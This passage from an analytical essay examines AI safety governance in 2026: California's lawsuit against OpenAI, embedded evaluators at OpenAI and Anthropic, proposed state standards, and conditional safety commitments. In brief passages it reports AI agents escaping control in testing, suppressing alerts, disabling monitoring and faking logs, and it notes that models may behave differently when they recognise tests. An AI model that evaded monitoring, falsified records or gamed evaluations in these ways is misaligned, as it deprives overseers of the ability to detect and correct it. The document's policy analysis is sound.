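Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and obstructed his investigation. He says the company told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

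OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had responded with "an extensive and transparent effort", including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and would continue to work with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

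Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Regulators elsewhere have used general laws like the Unfair Competition Law against false green claims. Bonta did not rely on SB 53, whose duties apply in addition to those under other laws and so do not prevent such a case.

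The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. SB 53's maximum is 400 times higher, but one misleading statement may count as many violations under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, with individual leaflets and other communications about the company's pelvic mesh implants counted as separate violations. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

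The public nuisance claim could matter more than the money. Companies accused of greenwashing can usually satisfy the law by correcting or deleting what they said. OpenAI could likewise stop promising secure tests, but that would not answer a claim that the tests themselves endanger the public. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Bonta first has to persuade the court that nuisance law, which California cities and counties have used against lead paint makers, also covers AI experiments.

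### What OpenAI changed before the lawsuit

OpenAI had announced changes to its testing before Bonta sued. In a report on 26 August, it said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. Two days earlier, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted a tougher version of a law it had opposed.

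These steps came five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident and before Bonta announced his formal investigation in September. Publicity and the embarrassment of the attack probably prompted most of them. The threat of legal action may have contributed, since State attorneys general (2026) had written to OpenAI on 4 August to say that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and should preserve its records.

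The new monitoring did not solve the problem. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, though the company did find and publish this itself.

Legal scrutiny has mainly produced information so far. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By November his office had a count of lost-control incidents about three times the public count. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents.

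SB 53 has had a more modest effect. It gave OpenAI a reason to publish the Frontier Governance Framework and gave the Midas Project a law to hold the company to, but the state has not yet publicly punished anyone for violating a framework.

### What evaluators can see from inside

Some of what outsiders know about the July attack comes from an investigation that OpenAI allowed two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to conduct. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to activity between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report in late August revealed the message board and the faked logs, but the investigators could not determine whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped the test earlier. Senator Blumenthal (2026)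 complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to longer-lasting access in the autumn. Anthropic described its arrangement in October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
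|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

METR has broader access at Anthropic than the other evaluators, who also have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI chose four organisations, which might find more than one could, but they could still miss a problem outside all four agreed scopes.

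Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, whereas the plants in the Gujarat experiment had to accept an auditor assigned at random. SB 53 does not require resident evaluators, so either company could decline to renew its agreements after a damaging report. The bad publicity this would attract gives the evaluators some protection.

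METR's work at Anthropic has uncovered information missing from the public documents. In October it reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed.

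On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

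The timing suggests that METR's findings influenced the announcement, or at least made it awkward to delay. But Anthropic gave a different reason, and it may have planned the announcement earlier. The public has to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, because readers can't check METR's reasoning in full. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster, which may be true.

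OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are only weeks old, so there has been little time for them to affect its conduct.

### California's proposals for state standards

On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would end the companies' freedom to write all their own rules. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main proposals:

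- The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent organisations would test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

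State standards would make it harder for a company to escape a rule by rewording it. If California had set the testing interval for Anthropic's models, the company could not have changed it from three months to six on its own. Regular inspections would also give the state evidence collected before an accident. The inspectors' independence would depend partly on who chooses and pays them. California has recently passed laws to create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, but a registered auditor may still depend on the company it audits for future work.

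Critics of detailed regulation had objected to this approach before Newsom released his proposals. AEI, a free-market research institute, argued in October that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and that requiring companies to disclose their practices is the right place to start. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, were more sympathetic to regulation but warned that acting too early could lock in rules that do not work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws, and think California will need to go further.

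This is close to Wijen's objection to uniform environmental standards. A state rule that required a particular test could keep companies running it long after models could recognise it. The objection is weaker against the proposals on incident reporting and shutdown, which do not depend on knowing the best test. It also does not justify letting a company ignore the standards it has chosen.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed a state AI safety bill in 2024, thinks the federal government should regulate AI. National rules would spare companies from following different standards in each state, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's proposals also need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it.

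## How far the evidence carries over to AI

California's proposals assume that inspectors could do for AI what they have done for mines and workplaces. The comparison works well for some failures. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological filters for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An outside inspector might have found that gap the way a mine inspector finds an unguarded machine.

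In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) argues that greenwashing and "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, both depend on claims that outsiders find hard to verify. One example is an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

But AI differs from older industries in ways that change which of the four fates is likely.

### Nobody can meter a model's safety

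In Gujarat, engineers measured the same chimneys again and found that auditors had lied. Nobody can recheck a model's safety that way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

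Even tests of ability can fail to show a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

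METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they were not confident that the methods behind Anthropic's conclusion would detect a higher risk. Once models become more capable, limited abilities will no longer keep the risk low, even if the company runs every test it promised.

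The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, before METR's staff got employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation in its *Risk Report* (2026) that this may be more common than the company believes. Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same, and European regulators responded by testing cars on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to watch models during ordinary work, which outsiders can do only if the company gives them access.

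All this makes ceremonial promises more likely to persist when they are about results, such as keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. A critic can seldom prove that a company has broken one. Companies can also cite ambiguous tests as a respectable reason to reword a threshold. Promises about actions are much easier to check. *Fortune* and the Midas Project found several broken ones just by reading what companies had published. Regulators could begin with these promises, though Wijen's trade-off would still apply, since a rule that is easy to check may do little for safety.

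Cotra thinks that outside investigators should for now focus on producing and publishing evidence. She argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that if scientists could see the evidence, they could judge the evaluators too. Publishing the evidence would help, but it might not settle much. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

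### The rules change faster than anyone can review them

Clothing brands had codes of conduct for 21 years before the Accord made some of their promises enforceable. The American chemical industry took 16 years to require outside certification. In AI, a little over two years passed between the first safety framework and a law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

Companies also rewrite the documents quickly. METR's index lists eight revisions of Anthropic's policy, about one every four months on average, and five of them came in 2026. If revisions arrived at random at that average rate, about half of reviews that took three months would come out after the policy had changed.

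Models also change. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. By then Anthropic had revised its policy at least twice and revealed a much stronger model, Claude Mythos.

The fast pace of AI development makes companies more likely to reword their safety frameworks. It also leaves less time for the slow kind of recoupling, where practice gradually comes to match policy. That process took years at the Equator banks and in the government agency Tilcsik studied. If a safety researcher spends a year persuading colleagues to take a clause seriously, the company may have removed the clause by then.

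The speed also helps critics, though, because each new model gives them another chance to compare a company's conduct with its promises. Google responded within days to complaints about missing reports. Campaigners against sweatshops sometimes waited years before another event, usually a factory fire, regained the public's attention.

### Promises that apply only later

Many of the most important clauses in AI frameworks apply only once a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk from misaligned models as practice for obligations that might apply in future. Before that report, the parts of Anthropic's policy that had come into force dealt mainly with people misusing its models.

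Nobody can catch a company breaking such a clause before a model reaches the threshold. The oil-spill plans that Clarke studied were similar, and Alyeska's sat on file for years before a tanker ran aground. But an AI developer defines its own threshold and then judges whether a model has crossed it, whereas an oil company does not decide whether there has been a spill.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best-documented case. The company redefined it in version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026. Its August risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

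Anthropic based its 10 November announcement on its overall rate of progress and on future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the announcement came almost four months late.

Anthropic made the statement in an amended filing for its stock-market listing. Investors can sue over false statements there, so the company had a reason to be candid that it would not have had in a blog post. As with the mine-safety records, the statement also reached investors whose money the company wanted.

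The pause in general releases later that month went beyond what the policy required, so it is some evidence of how worried Anthropic's managers were, but only weak evidence that the clause itself constrained their decision.

OpenAI had made a stronger promise, to halt development of a "critical" model. On 7 August it paused parts of the development of Astra after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI later classed Astra as critical for cybersecurity, but Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that it was still on track for a wide release, and it came out in September. The Hugging Face attack may have been the main reason for the pause, as it may have been for OpenAI's new monitoring.

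Conditional promises are therefore likely to persist while the threshold is far off, whether or not the company means them. A clause that has lasted two years without ever applying is still untested. Once models get close to the threshold, companies can respond in different ways within months. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards early but withdrew its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models, while OpenAI paused for a few weeks and then released its model.

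### What staff can enforce from inside

Specialists who believed in a rule helped put it into practice at the Equator banks and in Tilcsik's agency. AI companies employ many people who worry about safety and could easily find another job, so staff pressure might work especially well there.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and a later count was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

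The statement put little pressure on employers because it asked no company to keep a particular promise. OpenAI endorsed it as a company (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Almost eight weeks earlier, on 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Staff had less success when their employers may not have wanted the same thing. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

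Resignations can draw attention to an unkept promise without leading the company to keep it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised share. OpenAI disbanded the team.

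That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition within days. Doing so cost it little compared with setting aside a fifth of its computing power. The change also made later disclosures easier, and SB 53 now protects some of them.

A company can also dispute what a resignation means. In September 2026, Amodei said in a television interview that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, was not mainly concerned about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026).

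Employees make real change more likely when a promise requires little of the company or when many of them would leave over it. Two things weaken their position. First, Cotra points out that company employees stand to gain far more than outside scientists from going faster. Second, a company loses less when an engineer resigns if a model can do more of the work, and Axios reported that by June Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code.

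### Competitors and governments

A good safety promise can also end because keeping it would let a rival get ahead. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to hold back a model until it is safer. The first developer's profit depends on what both of them do, and the second faces the same choice:

| First developer | Second developer waits | Second developer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | $3 billion | Nothing |
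| Releases | $5 billion | $1 billion |

Whatever the second developer does, the first earns more by releasing. Both therefore release and earn $1 billion each, although they would have earned $3 billion each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used for the developers' position. A penalty for releasing would have to exceed $2 billion to change the outcome. SB 53's fines are far smaller, and a company that never promised to wait would not have to pay them.

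When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise, one of its executives told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The promises that replaced it, to wait if competitors do, are a sensible answer to the dilemma, but they work only if each company can tell what the others are doing. Cotra says companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which seldom contain enough detail.

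Governments can press AI companies to restrict their models or penalize them for doing so. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, and it had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #77*). It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Like Brazil's soy traders, Anthropic was penalized for a restriction that had a real effect.

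Competition and government hostility both make companies more likely to withdraw from a promise, however good it is. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is an example of the effect of government hostility. AI companies have more to lose than the banks did, because building models is their main business, while the alliance covered only part of a bank's business. A government that shares a company's aim can instead help keep a restriction in place, at least until officials are satisfied.

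### Drafts for a law or a substitute for one

If no company can keep a demanding promise alone, such promises may only ever have been useful as drafts for laws that bind every company. Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), before he joined Anthropic. Companies could start with imperfect commitments and improve them through use, and regulators could later enforce the ones that worked. Because the most burdensome precautions would apply only if AI developed dangerous abilities, people who disagreed about how soon that would happen could still agree on the rules. On this view, we should expect companies to rewrite their commitments often.

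The record partly supports him. Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's law and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Legislators accepted the Harkin–Engel Protocol instead of passing a law on cocoa, but California's legislators wrote the AI companies' promises into law.

Critics think the companies are now using their influence to hold back stricter rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected to a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding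 rules on how it uses models internally.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better, but defended the second framework as necessary for flexibility.

It is hard to show that voluntary frameworks delayed regulation, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without them. When Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024, he objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He did not argue that the companies' own promises made it unnecessary.

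But SB 53 still lets companies rewrite the promises it enforces. If the frameworks were early drafts of binding law, later laws should set thresholds that companies cannot change, as Newsom's proposed minimum standards would. If Congress overrides the states and leaves the thresholds to the companies, the frameworks will have helped AI developers avoid binding rules, much as the Protocol helped chocolate makers.
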